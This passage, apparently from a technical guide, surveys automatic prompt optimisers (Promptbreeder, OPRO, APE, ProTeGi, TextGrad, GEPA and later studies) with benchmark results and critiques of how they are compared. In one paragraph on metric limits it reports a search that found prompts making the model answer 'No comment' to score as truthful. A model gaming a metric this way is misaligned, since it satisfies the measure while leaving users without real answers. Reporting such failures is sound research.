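The self-reference is limited because $H$, the operators, the tournaments and the metric all stay fixed. A mutation prompt also gets its whole unit's score, so it can survive just because the unit contains a task prompt that was already good.

One of the list operators sorts prompts from worst to best but deliberately labels the list as running from best to worst, because with the true label the model produced near-copies of the last entry. In early trials, Fernando and colleagues found that the model couldn't use numerical scores, whereas in OPRO the scores helped.

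### What the GSM8K results showed

Fernando and colleagues reported that Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L and no demonstrations. In the same table, OPRO's prompt scored 80.2%, APE's 77.9%, and the best hand-written prompt, which asks for a plan before the solution, 60.5%. On StrategyQA, Promptbreeder scored 71.8%, compared with 50.1% for that hand-written prompt. On hate speech detection, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, and a one-line instruction scored 80%.

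The winning GSM8K prompt was the word "SOLUTION", followed by a stray quotation mark. For simple addition and subtraction problems, the second task prompt was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." People are unlikely to write such prompts by hand, which is a good argument for searching by score. Yang and colleagues also argue for it by showing that similar prompts can score very differently. On PaLM 2-L, "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8% and "Let's solve the problem together" 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%.

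The ranking of the methods is much less certain. APE's prompt, which begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way", scored 77.9% in Promptbreeder's table but 58.8% when Yang and colleagues ran it on the same model and dataset. Differences in set-up, such as where the prompt goes and how the answer is extracted, evidently moved the score by 19 points. Promptbreeder scored less than 4 points above OPRO, whose 80.2% matches the figure Yang and colleagues had published from their own set-up.

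PaLM 2-L was also unusually easy to improve. It scored 34.0% without an instruction, so much of the gain probably came from getting a text-continuing model to write out its working at all. On text-bison, a related model trained to follow instructions, the score was 56.8% without an instruction, 64.4% with "Let's think step by step" and 68.5% with the best OPRO prompt. The gain over the step-by-step prompt was about half as large as on PaLM 2-L. In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4's first answers scored 95.5%, so a better prompt could add at most 4.5 points. The 2023 results show that a search can find wording that brings out an ability the model already has, but they are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain, since current models usually write out their reasoning unprompted.

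### Did the self-reference help?

Fernando and colleagues removed parts of Promptbreeder one at a time, using 200 evaluations and a population of 10. Removing any of the self-referential parts hurt performance on nearly every dataset. Performance fell most when the search started from the plain task description instead of prompts rewritten with thinking styles, which suggests that a varied start mattered more than evolving the mutation prompts.

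Promptbreeder also reports how often each operator produced a unit that scored higher than its parent on GSM8K. The most successful operator, at 42%, wrote a new mutation prompt from the task description and a thinking style, without using earlier mutation prompts. Improving an existing mutation prompt succeeded 23% of the time, and ordinary direct mutation 12%. These rates include lucky scores, since an exact copy of a parent could beat it on a fresh batch nearly half the time.

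The best mutation prompt that evolved during a GSM8K run was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", which is identical, apart from the spelling, to the fixed text $H$ that the researchers had written. The evidence supports trying many kinds of rewriting, but it doesn't show that the rewriting instructions improved over the generations.

Promptbreeder gives the clearest evidence that a search starting from a vague prompt needs solved examples in its proposals. With the uninformative description "Solve the Problem", it scored 81.6% on hate speech detection, but 64.6% without the Lamarckian operator, which writes prompts from solved examples. A search that starts from a clear prompt may hardly use such examples. On GSM8K, where the description was adequate, the same operator had the lowest success rate of all the operators, 6.3%.

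### When scores are enough

Searching by score suits tasks where a program can check answers cheaply and there is no feedback on why an answer is wrong. Sorting messages by urgency nearly fits this description. Scoring 100 instructions on the 66 validation messages takes 6,600 short calls, which costs about 50 cents at the prices assumed earlier. It is sensible to generate candidates and select the best first, and to try an iterative search only if their scores differ by more than noise. MIPRO's results suggest that the search should include demonstrations too. Searching by score is a poor fit for an agent that takes minutes per run, because a search like Promptbreeder's needs hundreds of thousands of calls.

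The most common failure is picking a prompt that scored well by luck. Yang and colleagues scored instructions for hard reasoning tasks on about 50 examples, and training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points above test accuracy. They argue that this overfitting does little harm if it affects every candidate to a similar extent, since the ranking stays the same. When they added a validation set, training and validation scores rose and fell together. The winning prompt still needs a test on fresh questions, since about half the optimised prompts that Zhang and colleagues tested scored below a plain prompt.

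A search can also overfit to the conditions under which it scores prompts. Zhou and colleagues scored instructions without demonstrations, and on three of 24 tasks, combining the chosen instruction with demonstrations hurt performance. If the final prompt will contain demonstrations, the candidates should include them during scoring.

When the candidate prompts lose diversity, their scores stop improving. At temperatures of 0 and 0.5, OPRO's optimiser model often proposed the same instruction for tens of steps, and at 1.5 and above it tended to make little use of the earlier instructions in its input. Logging the number of distinct candidates at each step reveals the repetition early. When Promptbreeder got stuck, Fernando and colleagues put random characters in front of the optimiser's input, lowered the scores of prompts that resembled many others, and let the sampling temperature evolve.

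A search also optimises only what the metric measures. When APE optimised only for truthfulness on a set of trick questions, it found instructions that led the model to answer "No comment", which is never false. In Promptbreeder's few-shot runs, performance came mostly from the worked examples, and the task prompts drifted into nonsense. A prompt for translating English into German ended up containing a line of machine code. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) measured how often answers changed when the prompt was slightly reworded. Searches for accuracy alone tended to raise accuracy without making the answers more stable, whereas searches that also scored stability improved both. Quickly reading the winning prompt and twenty of its outputs will catch the more obvious cases.

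## Rewriting prompts from diagnosed failures: ProTeGi, TextGrad and GEPA

The searches described so far compare prompts by score, which doesn't show what to write next. For example, Alex Turner's message would still have scored 0.63 if the model had got the urgency right and the sentiment wrong. An optimiser model that reads the message, the answer and the correct labels can identify that the target model mistook a polite closing for a deadline, then add a rule about courtesies even if no earlier candidate contained one.

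More specific textual feedback gives the optimiser model more information for revising the prompt. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes a system that looks for errors in clinical notes. Its feedback includes the faulty sentence and the corrected version, so the optimiser model can identify the missing clinical reasoning, such as which drug suits the symptoms, and add it to the prompt.

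The diagnosis has to be right, though. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agents that reflected on a failure were significantly more likely to avoid it later when they had noticed the failure, found the step where it happened and identified the cause. Agents that found the step but misjudged the cause tended to do worse. A written critique is a model's guess about what went wrong, so the methods in this section also score the rewritten prompts.

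### ProTeGi: critique, edit, select

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, which keeps a "beam" of the four best prompts so far. At each step it does the following for every prompt in the beam:

1. The target model answers 64 training examples, and the program collects the errors.
2. A language model reads the prompt with a group of four errors and gives four reasons "why the prompt could have gotten these examples wrong".
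3. For each reason, the model writes a new prompt that fixes the problem.
4. The model paraphrases each new prompt twice.

One group of errors therefore gives four edited prompts and eight paraphrases. The program randomly keeps eight candidates per parent, so a full beam produces up to 32 new prompts. It scores them, carries the best four into the next step, and stops after six steps.

One example comes from a dataset of political statements. The starting prompt asked whether a statement was a lie (Yes) or not (No), and the model wrongly accepted a Texas senator's claim that small businesses were closing in record numbers. The critique was that the prompt ignored the speaker's possible biases. The edited prompt mentioned biases but also asked whether the statement was "true (Yes) or false (No)", which swapped the meanings of the two answers. In another example, the task was to detect attempts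 to get round an AI system's safeguards, and the model made an error on a request about child grooming techniques. The edited prompt asked the model to detect messages about grooming, which is a different task. Scoring should remove edits like these.

To score candidates cheaply, ProTeGi spends more answers on the promising ones. In the best-performing version, each round scores the prompt $p$ with the highest value of

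$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(p)}},$$

where $Q(p)$ is its average score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of answers behind that average, $t$ is the round, and $c$ is a constant that Pryzant and colleagues set to 2. The second term favours prompts with few answers. Suppose that in round 10 one prompt averages 0.80 over 40 answers and another 0.75 over 10. Their values are $0.80 + 0.48 = 1.28$ and $0.75 + 0.96 = 1.71$, so the second prompt gets the next answers. With 25 answers per prompt on average, this rule led to a final score of 0.83 on the safeguards task, compared with 0.77 when every prompt got the same number.

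Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi on four classification tasks with GPT-3.5. On average, it beat the starting prompts by 15.3% and a search that only paraphrased prompts, like APE's iterative version, by 3.9%. Keeping a beam gave scores of 0.85, 0.67 and 0.88 on three tasks, slightly better than the 0.82, 0.63 and 0.85 from following a single line of edits. Test scores peaked after about three of the six steps, so longer runs were mostly unhelpful.

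### TextGrad: critiques for a chain of calls

ProTeGi improves a single prompt, but in a system with several model calls, the fault may lie in an earlier call. At the support desk, for example, agent B may choose the wrong urgency because agent A extracted a misleading fact. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) handles this by working backwards from the result and critiquing each text that led to it. The table shows an invented run for the support desk.

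| Text under review | Critique |
|---|---|
| B's label, "medium" | The correct label is low. The message contains no hazard and no deadline. |
| A's list of facts | It gives "awaiting a response" as a deadline. Only dates and times by which something must happen belong there. |
| A's prompt | It asks for "anything about timing". It should define a deadline and exclude polite closings. |

Each request for a critique contains the text under review, the output it led to, and the critique of that output. In a final call, the model rewrites A's prompt in line with the last critique. If several later calls use a text, TextGrad gathers the critiques from all of them. A system with $n$ connections between its texts needs at most $n$ extra calls for critiques per round. The requests are worded the same way for every task.

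Yuksekgonul and colleagues used GPT-4o to improve prompts for the weaker GPT-3.5. The starting prompt already included an instruction to reason step by step. They ran each search for 12 rounds with three training examples per round, and adopted a new prompt only if it raised the validation score. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on counting objects, from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 76.7% to 79.8% on sorting words.

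TextGrad can also revise a single answer instead of a prompt, much as Reflexion and Self-Refine do. On Leetcode Hard, GPT-4o solved 23% of the problems in one try, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad. On GPQA's science questions, TextGrad raised accuracy from 51% to 55%. Voting alone might account for some of that gain, because TextGrad took a majority vote over its successive answers and the baseline was a single answer.

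### Why "gradient" is an analogy

Pryzant and colleagues call their critiques gradients, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the backward pass as a chain rule, though they call the term "gradient" a metaphor. In calculus, the gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight. A small enough step against a nonzero gradient always lowers the loss on the same data, and the chain rule gives the exact slope for an early layer from the slopes of later ones. A critique has no size and comes with no such guarantee. The "step" is a request to rewrite the prompt, and how much the prompt changes depends on the model.

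Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested how closely critiques behave like gradients. If they did, wrong answers in the training data should make the prompt worse. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet optimise prompts for science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operations, using 30 training questions per task. When they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones, test accuracy didn't fall significantly on any task. They also compared the chain of critiques with a single request for a better prompt. The chain did significantly better on the logic puzzles, but there was no significant difference on the other two tasks.

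Their explanation is that the rewritten prompts mostly gain general advice, such as to reason step by step, avoid answering "unknown", or keep the answer short enough to finish. The model can write such advice whatever the labels are. TextGrad's final prompt for GSM8K fits this explanation, since its instructions are to restate the problem, break it into steps and check the calculations.

With 30 runs per variant, the tests had a 79% chance of detecting a large loss of accuracy, so they could miss smaller ones. Variants that also used a validation set had only five runs each. Correct labels should matter more when the task has rules the model can't guess. For example, the support desk's own meaning of "urgent" appears only in its labels, so wrong labels there would probably teach a wrong rule.

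### GEPA's loop

GEPA also rewrites prompts from critiques, but it keeps many candidates and has an unusual rule for choosing which one to revise. It can optimise systems with several model calls, and it rewrites one call's prompt at a time. The optimiser model reads only training examples. Agrawal and colleagues call the validation set the Pareto set because its scores also decide which candidates GEPA revises. The search starts by scoring the system with its original prompts on every validation example. Then it repeats these steps:

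1. Draw a parent from the pool of candidates.
2. Choose the model call whose prompt will change, taking the calls in turn.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch of three training examples, and record the trajectories, scores and textual feedback.
4. Give the optimiser model the call's current prompt along with these records, and have it write a new one.
5. Run the child, which is the parent with that one prompt replaced, on the same three examples.
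6. If the child's average score is higher than the parent's, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

One of Agrawal and colleagues' systems answers HotpotQA questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The first search uses the question itself. One model call summarises the results, and a second call uses the question and the summary to write the next search query. The original prompt for the second call was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

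Suppose a system is asked for the population of the island group that a small parish belongs to, and its first search finds only the page about the parish. With the original prompt, the model might just rephrase the question as its next query. The textual feedback lists the relevant documents still missing, such as the page on the island group. From the trajectory and this list, the optimiser model can work out that the query repeated the question when it should have moved on to the wider region.

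The prompt that GEPA produced for GPT-4.1 mini includes a general version of this lesson. According to the prompt, the first search often covers only one entity, and the model should look for the broader or related thing suggested by the summary instead of paraphrasing the question. In one example, the summary covers a small civil parish but the question is about the wider region, so the suggested query is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

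The instructions to the optimiser model encourage prompts like this. The model is told to collect all the niche facts about the task, because the target model may not have them later, and to include any strategy that generalises. This helps when the facts apply to the whole task, but each rewrite uses only three examples, so details of a single example can also end up in the prompt for every input.

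### Choosing which prompt to revise

Agrawal and colleagues found that a search that always revises the candidate with the best average score tends to get stuck, editing one prompt without improving it until the budget runs out. GEPA instead finds the candidates that share the highest score on each validation example. From these it drops every candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other matches or beats it on every example and beats it on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front, and GEPA samples a parent from them with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each has the top score.

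Suppose there are three candidates and four validation examples:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.9** | 0.2 | **0.5** | **0.4** | 0.500 |
| B | 0.3 | **0.8** | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.475 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | **0.4** | 0.275 |

C shares the top score on example 4, but A matches it there and beats it on the other three, so GEPA drops C. A then has the top score, alone or tied, on three examples and B on two, so GEPA picks A to revise with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A rule that always picked the best average would never revise B, although B's prompt evidently contains something that helps with example 2.

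When each answer is simply right or wrong, the draw is closer to even. Each candidate gets credit for the examples it solved and also for those that no candidate solved, since a score of 0 ties for the top there. Suppose there are 300 examples, 60 of which no candidate solved. A prompt that solves 180 has a weight of 240, and one that solves 150 has a weight of 210. Weak candidates also rarely drop out, because among 300 examples there is nearly always one that a weaker prompt got right and a stronger one got wrong, if only by luck. GEPA therefore spreads its effort across many candidates and relies on the final average to pick the winner.

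Using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the parent and left the rest of GEPA unchanged. In HoVer, the system must find the Wikipedia pages needed to check a claim, and in PUPA it must get help from an outside model without leaking personal data. The table gives test scores in per cent.

| Task | Original prompts | Always the best average | Beam of four | Pareto front |
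|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 58.33 | 57.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 30.44 | 36.39 | 38.61 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 45.33 | 41.00 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 85.45 | 81.08 | 91.85 |
| Average | 48.84 | 54.89 | 53.95 | 61.28 |
| Gain | | +6.05 | +5.11 | +12.44 |

Choosing prompts from the Pareto front did best on all four tasks, beating the strategy of always revising the best prompt by 4 to 8 points. A 4-point gap on HotpotQA's 300 test questions could be chance, but wins of this size on all four tasks are fairly convincing for this model. On IFBench, always revising the best prompt left the score 6 points lower than at the start. IFBench's test set includes kinds of constraint that don't appear in the training or validation data, so a search that specialises in the known constraints can easily do worse on the new ones.

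### Merging two lines of improvement

GEPA changes one prompt at a time, so one lineage of candidates may improve the search query while another improves the final answer. An optional merge step combines such candidates without asking a model to write anything. It looks for two candidates on the Pareto front that share an ancestor and score at least as well on average as that ancestor. Neither candidate can descend from the other, and at least one call's prompt must have changed in one lineage but not in the other.

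The merged system starts as a copy of the ancestor. For each call, if only one descendant changed the prompt, the merged system takes the changed version. If both changed it, the merged system takes the version from the descendant with the higher average score. Suppose the original HotpotQA system has query prompt $q_0$ and answer prompt $a_0$, and two descendants have $(q_1, a_0)$ and $(q_0, a_1)$. The merged system has $(q_1, a_1)$. This works if the gains from the two changes add together, which is more likely when neither new prompt changes the format of the output passed to the next call.

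Agrawal and colleagues allowed at most five merges per run, with mixed results. With GPT-4.1 mini, merging raised the average over six tasks from 65.22 to 66.36. The score rose 5 points on HoVer but fell more than 3 on HotpotQA. With Qwen3 8B, the average fell from 54.85 to 52.40, mostly because the IFBench score dropped from 38.61 to 28.23. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that merges came at the wrong time for the smaller model, before the lines had become different enough. Until someone tests that, it makes sense to run GEPA without merging first, then try merging if two lines have clearly improved different prompts.

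### What the optimiser model should read

By default, GEPA shows the optimiser model three training examples in shuffled order, whether or not the parent prompt got them right. Several studies from 2026 examined whether better-chosen evidence produces better prompts.

Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, compared nine strategies within one search modelled on GEPA. Qwen3.5-9B both performed the tasks and rewrote the prompts. In each of 20 rounds, it answered 20 training questions using the parent prompt, then wrote five new prompts, each from three of those answers. The table gives test accuracy for the starting prompt and five of the strategies. In the last column, the model saw only the current prompt and a task description when rewriting, but the search still checked the new prompts on three examples.

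| Dataset | Starting prompt | Failures only | Random mix | Balanced failures and successes | Alternately none and a random mix | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 34.0 | 67.7 | 47.3 | 62.2 | 46.6 | 46.3 |
| Olympiad maths | 62.7 | 70.2 | 62.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 | 68.2 |
| GPQA | 65.3 | 62.2 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 63.3 |
| HotpotQA | 37.6 | 36.9 | 40.2 | 36.9 | 45.3 | 37.6 |
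| IFBench | 30.0 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 36.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
| Average | 45.9 | 53.9 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 51.1 | 50.4 |

Showing only failures gave the largest average gain, 8.0 points, but nearly all of it came from one dataset, LiveBench-Math. Without that dataset, the average gain was 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for showing no examples. The starting score on LiveBench-Math also looks unusually low, since the same model scored 53.3% before any optimisation in a separate study by the same researchers, with a somewhat different set-up. The search counted any answer that hit the output limit as a failure, so some of the gain may have come from prompts that led to shorter answers.

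The study ran only one search per strategy and dataset, and the test sets had 98 to 150 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. For example, one strategy not in the table kept the starting prompt on GPQA and scored 66.4%, although the same prompt had scored 65.3% in a separate evaluation. The study does show fairly clearly that a model can often improve a prompt without seeing any examples, as long as something tests the result. This agrees with Melcer and colleagues' view that much of the gain comes from general advice.

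Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, argue that the examples should be similar to one another, so that the optimiser model can identify what separates failures from successes. Their method uses a decision tree to split the training questions by simple conditions such as answer length. It then picks a branch with many errors and gives the optimiser model failures and successes from that branch, together with the conditions that define it.

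They tested a single rewrite on HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 mini. They used 2,000 training questions to find the branches, 500 validation questions to accept or reject the edit, and 500 test questions for the results in the table.

| Evidence for the rewrite | Test accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 51.4% | | |
| Failures only, one branch | 54.6% | 35 | 19 |
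| Failures and successes, random | 59.0% | 52 | 14 |
| Failures and successes, one branch | 60.4% | 54 | 9 |

Adding successes made more difference than the decision tree did, since the two versions with successes differ by only 1.4 points. The edits made with successes broke fewer answers, probably because the optimiser model could see what to preserve. Most of the failures in the chosen branch were full sentences where the dataset expected a name or a year, so the winning edit added a rule asking for just the short answer as it appears in the text. A competent person could have written that rule after reading a few failures.

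Edits still need validation. A second edit, meant to stop the model from leaving out qualifiers, fixed 7 validation answers but broke 36, so the search rejected it.

The two studies seem to disagree about using only failures, but their results on HotpotQA are loosely compatible. In Zhou and Cheng's experiment, the search given only failures never found a prompt better than the original on that dataset, while three of the five strategies that used a random mix did. The balanced mix didn't, so the results agree only in part. Successes may help because they show the required form of an answer, which decides many of the scores on HotpotQA. Failures may be more useful in maths, where the lesson is often a missing step in the method.

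*AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) keeps GEPA's default minibatch of three examples but may swap the last one for an example that targets a known weakness of the parent. For instance, if the task is to track what a customer wants during a conversation, and the stored scores show that the parent often gets the customer's intent wrong, the method looks for a training conversation that tests intents. This requires no extra model calls, but someone has to write rules for each task that link examples to weaknesses.

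Across six benchmarks, the average validation score at the end of the main searches was 0.7 to 3.0 points higher than GEPA's. The gains were clearest early in the search. In the first study on customer conversations, prompts found with half the budget scored higher than GEPA's full-budget prompts, by 7.7 points on new conversations with familiar services and 5.2 points on those with unfamiliar services. In a replication with ten runs instead of five, the lead on familiar services shrank to 1.3 points, and the half-budget prompts scored 1.4 points lower than GEPA's on unfamiliar services. At the full budget, the average validation scores in the replication were equal.

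Swapping in a random example did no better than the default, so the targeting matters. Replacing all three examples with hard or neglected ones helped early on, but then improvement stalled. Targeted examples therefore seem most useful when the budget is too small for the default schedule to get through the training data.

### When to validate

GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score candidates, and few produce anything for the optimiser model to read. With 300 validation examples, each attempt uses six rollouts on the minibatch (three for the parent and three for the child), and each child that passes uses 300 more. The search on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B had a budget of 6,871 rollouts, enough to validate about 21 children. Agrawal and colleagues count only 79 to 737 training rollouts in the searches that found their best prompts. They suggest using a smaller validation set or one that changes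 during the search.

A stricter check on the minibatch would also save rollouts, because three examples filter candidates poorly. Suppose the parent has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, and a child passes the check if it outscores its parent on three questions. A child that is no better than its parent then passes 34% of the time, and one that is 10 points better passes only 44% of the time.

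Real searches show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues examined 458 children that had passed this check in 60 searches on AIME, LiveBench-Math and IFBench. On the full validation set, 233 beat their parent, 54 tied and 171 did worse. The correlation between a child's gain on the minibatch and its gain on the validation set was only 0.08. These figures may be slightly pessimistic, because GEPA tends to draw parents that were lucky on the validation set and are therefore harder to beat there. But they show that GEPA relies mainly on the validation set to tell good edits from bad ones.

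*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) separates writing prompts from validating them. The search builds a pool of 100 prompts using only training examples. It runs each parent prompt on 15 training questions, and the optimiser model writes five new prompts, each from a different group of three answers that includes at least one error. A new prompt joins the pool if it beats its parent on the three questions used to write it, and it can then become a parent without a validation score. When the pool is full, the search validates 20 of the prompts and returns the best.

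If one child in three passes the check, building the pool takes about 60 parents and 1,800 answers. With 300 validation examples, validating 20 prompts takes another 6,000 answers, compared with 30,000 for all 100 prompts. Each parent's answers are also used for five rewrites, which can run at the same time.

Zhou and Cheng tried two ways of choosing the 20 prompts. One picks them at random. The other trains a small neural network to predict a prompt's validation score from its text, and prefers prompts that have a high predicted score or are unlike those already tried. Each rule did better in five of ten comparisons. Averaged over five benchmarks, the random rule raised Qwen3.5-9B from 41.4% to 45.2% and the network raised it to 45.7%, while GEPA reached 43.0% with 30 validations. The random rule did about as well as the network, which suggests that the benefit comes from having a large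 and varied pool. A network trained on at most 19 scores may also be unable to predict much.

The most efficient design depends on how long a rollout takes. For an agent that takes minutes per task, it makes sense to write many prompts and validate few. The support desk has only 66 validation messages, so validating 20 children takes 1,320 short calls, and the desk can validate every child that passes the check. It could also make the check stricter by running parent and child on ten messages instead of three, while the optimiser model still reads only three. This takes 14 more calls per attempt. Under the same assumptions as before, a child that is 10 points better would then pass about 59% of the time, and one that is no better about 41%.

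## Comparing prompt optimisers with one another

A paper that introduces a prompt optimiser usually reports that it beats earlier ones. But the starting prompt, the number of rollouts, the feedback each method receives and the scoring script can each change a score by several points, often as much as the gap between two optimisers.

### GEPA against its rivals

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, TextGrad and Trace, a library in which a model revises a program's prompts after reading a record of its run. The target model was GPT-4.1 mini, and the table gives test scores in per cent.

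| Task | Original prompts | Trace | MIPROv2 | TextGrad | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 38.00 | 60.33 | 58.00 | 62.33 | 69.00 |
| IFBench | 47.79 | 51.19 | 49.15 | 48.64 | 52.72 |
| HoVer | 46.33 | 46.00 | 48.33 | 47.67 | 51.67 |
| PUPA | 78.57 | 74.18 | 83.37 | 85.68 | 94.47 |
| AIME 2025 | 49.33 | 45.33 | 51.33 | 46.67 | 59.33 |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 60.74 | 61.84 | 63.84 | 64.13 |
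| Average | 53.03 | 56.30 | 58.67 | 59.14 | 65.22 |
| Gain | | +3.27 | +5.64 | +6.11 | +12.19 |

GEPA came first on all six tasks, and the budgets were close to equal. Agrawal and colleagues counted the rollouts MIPROv2 used on each task (between 2,270 and 6,926) and capped the other methods at about the same number. Over the six tasks, GEPA cost $86 and MIPROv2 cost $76.

The feedback was less equal because TextGrad and Trace ran inside the Trace library, which couldn't pass separate feedback to each model call. GEPA could, which probably helped it in systems with several steps, such as the one for HotpotQA.

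HotpotQA also dominates the averages. Over the other five tasks, the average gain was 8.4 points for GEPA, 2.8 for MIPROv2 and 2.5 for TextGrad, while Trace lost 0.6. About a third of GEPA's lead over TextGrad comes from AIME, where the test is 30 problems, each asked five times. The table has one score per method and task, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the search were run again.

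### How much comes from writing and selecting alone

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, removed reflection, revision and the Pareto front to see how much of the gain remained. In each round, the target model reads a few randomly chosen training examples and writes a new prompt. The program scores the prompt on a fixed sample of 15 to 50 validation examples and keeps it if it beats the best so far. This generate-and-select method is much like APE's. The final prompt includes the training examples only if the model copies them into it.

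Chen also reran GEPA and MIPROv2. The table shows test scores for GPT-4.1 mini.

| Task | Original prompts | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Generate-and-select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 55.00 | 65.00 | 59.00 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 51.19 | 49.83 | 51.53 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 47.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 83.59 | 90.10 | 94.09 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.00 | 46.67 | 48.00 | 48.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 57.30 | 64.21 | 59.52 |
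| Average | 50.20 | 56.85 | 61.14 | 61.14 |

The equal averages are a coincidence, since GEPA led on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math while generate-and-select led on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench. The results come from single runs, and Chen presents them as points on a scale of cost and accuracy, not as a ranking. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 62.46 and generate-and-select 62.05.

Generate-and-select used an average of 1,761 rollouts per task, compared with GEPA's 3,936, and cost $7.70 instead of $11.34. Most of its rollouts went to one task, HoVer, where it first scored 45.67 with 620 rollouts. Chen then extended that run to 7,068 rollouts, about as many as GEPA used. With the short run, generate-and-select's average score would have been 59.6, 1.5 points below GEPA's, for about a sixth of the rollouts. This comparison seems more useful for someone with a small budget.

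A larger rollout budget didn't always help. On HotpotQA, using six times as many rollouts raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 59.00 to 63.67, close to GEPA's, but slightly lowered Qwen3 8B's. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the rollouts raised validation scores but lowered test scores, as one would expect if the search was mostly finding prompts that happened to do well on the validation set.

The simple method also produced shorter prompts. For PUPA, its prompt had 270 tokens and GEPA's had 1,180. At the support desk's assumed price, the shorter prompt costs $13.50 over 100,000 messages and the longer one costs $59.

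Chen suggests that GEPA may lead on HotpotQA because it reads trajectories, as a failure on that benchmark can start in either of two searches. The experiment can't confirm this because it removed several parts of GEPA at once.

### The same starting prompts, different scores

Both papers measured the original prompts on the same six benchmarks with the same two models, so their scores should roughly agree.

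| Task | Qwen3 8B, Agrawal and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, Chen | GPT-4.1 mini, Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 40.33 | 38.00 | 36.10 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 38.61 | 47.79 | 48.13 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 33.67 | 46.33 | 40.33 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 78.57 | 80.81 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 47.33 | 49.33 | 40.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 65.01 | 58.20 | 55.80 |

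Most pairs are within about 2 points of each other, but Qwen3 8B's AIME scores are 20 points apart. Each paper has 150 answers to the same 30 problems, so the standard error of the difference is at most 5.8 points, and chance variation between answers can't explain the gap. The set-ups must have differed, perhaps in the output limit, the software that ran the model or the scoring script. The 9-point gap for GPT-4.1 mini could be chance.

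In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B from 27.33 to 32.00 on AIME, still 15 points below Chen's score without any optimisation. The gap between the two papers' unoptimised scores is larger than any optimiser's effect on this task, so comparing optimisers using scores from different papers is close to meaningless.

Comparing methods within one paper is safer because they share a set-up, but the result can still depend on that set-up. MIPROv2 lowered Qwen3 8B's AIME score from 27.33 to 20.00 in one paper and raised it from 47.33 to 58.00 in the other, so a 3-point lead on one benchmark could easily reverse in another laboratory.

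GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 is more trustworthy because it appears in both papers. GEPA's average was higher on both models in each paper, by 6.6 and 7.0 points in the original experiments and by 4.3 and 4.9 in Chen's.

### Reflective optimisers that didn't help

Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA and SkillOpt on two newer reasoning models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the optimiser model. The HotpotQA score measures word overlap with the expected answer, and the maths score is the percentage of correct answers.

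| Prompt | HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | Maths, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Maths, Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 81.5 | 82.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| GEPA | 80.9 | 82.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| SkillOpt | 75.3 | 78.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 |

GEPA gained nothing on HotpotQA in this study, although it had gained 31 points with GPT-4.1 mini in Agrawal and colleagues' study. Their system had to search Wikipedia, and GEPA learned to write better queries. Here, the prompt already contains the relevant passages, so there are no queries to improve. On Qwen, GEPA returned the one-line prompt.

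SkillOpt made both models worse on HotpotQA. With DeepSeek, it accepted one edit out of 20, which raised the score on its selection questions by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2. The edit added an instruction to include qualifiers, so the model might answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the dataset's answer was "8,211". With Qwen, the accepted edit raised the selection score by 15.6 points and lowered the test score by 3.2.

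Giummarra and colleagues also ran the whole Qwen experiment twice, including the searches, and three of the four optimised texts came out different. On maths, SkillOpt beat GEPA by 86.4% to 85.2% in the first run, but GEPA won by 90.4% to 86.4% in the second. Some of this change came from the server, since failed calls counted as wrong answers and the first run had far more of them. A single run would not have shown that the winner could change.

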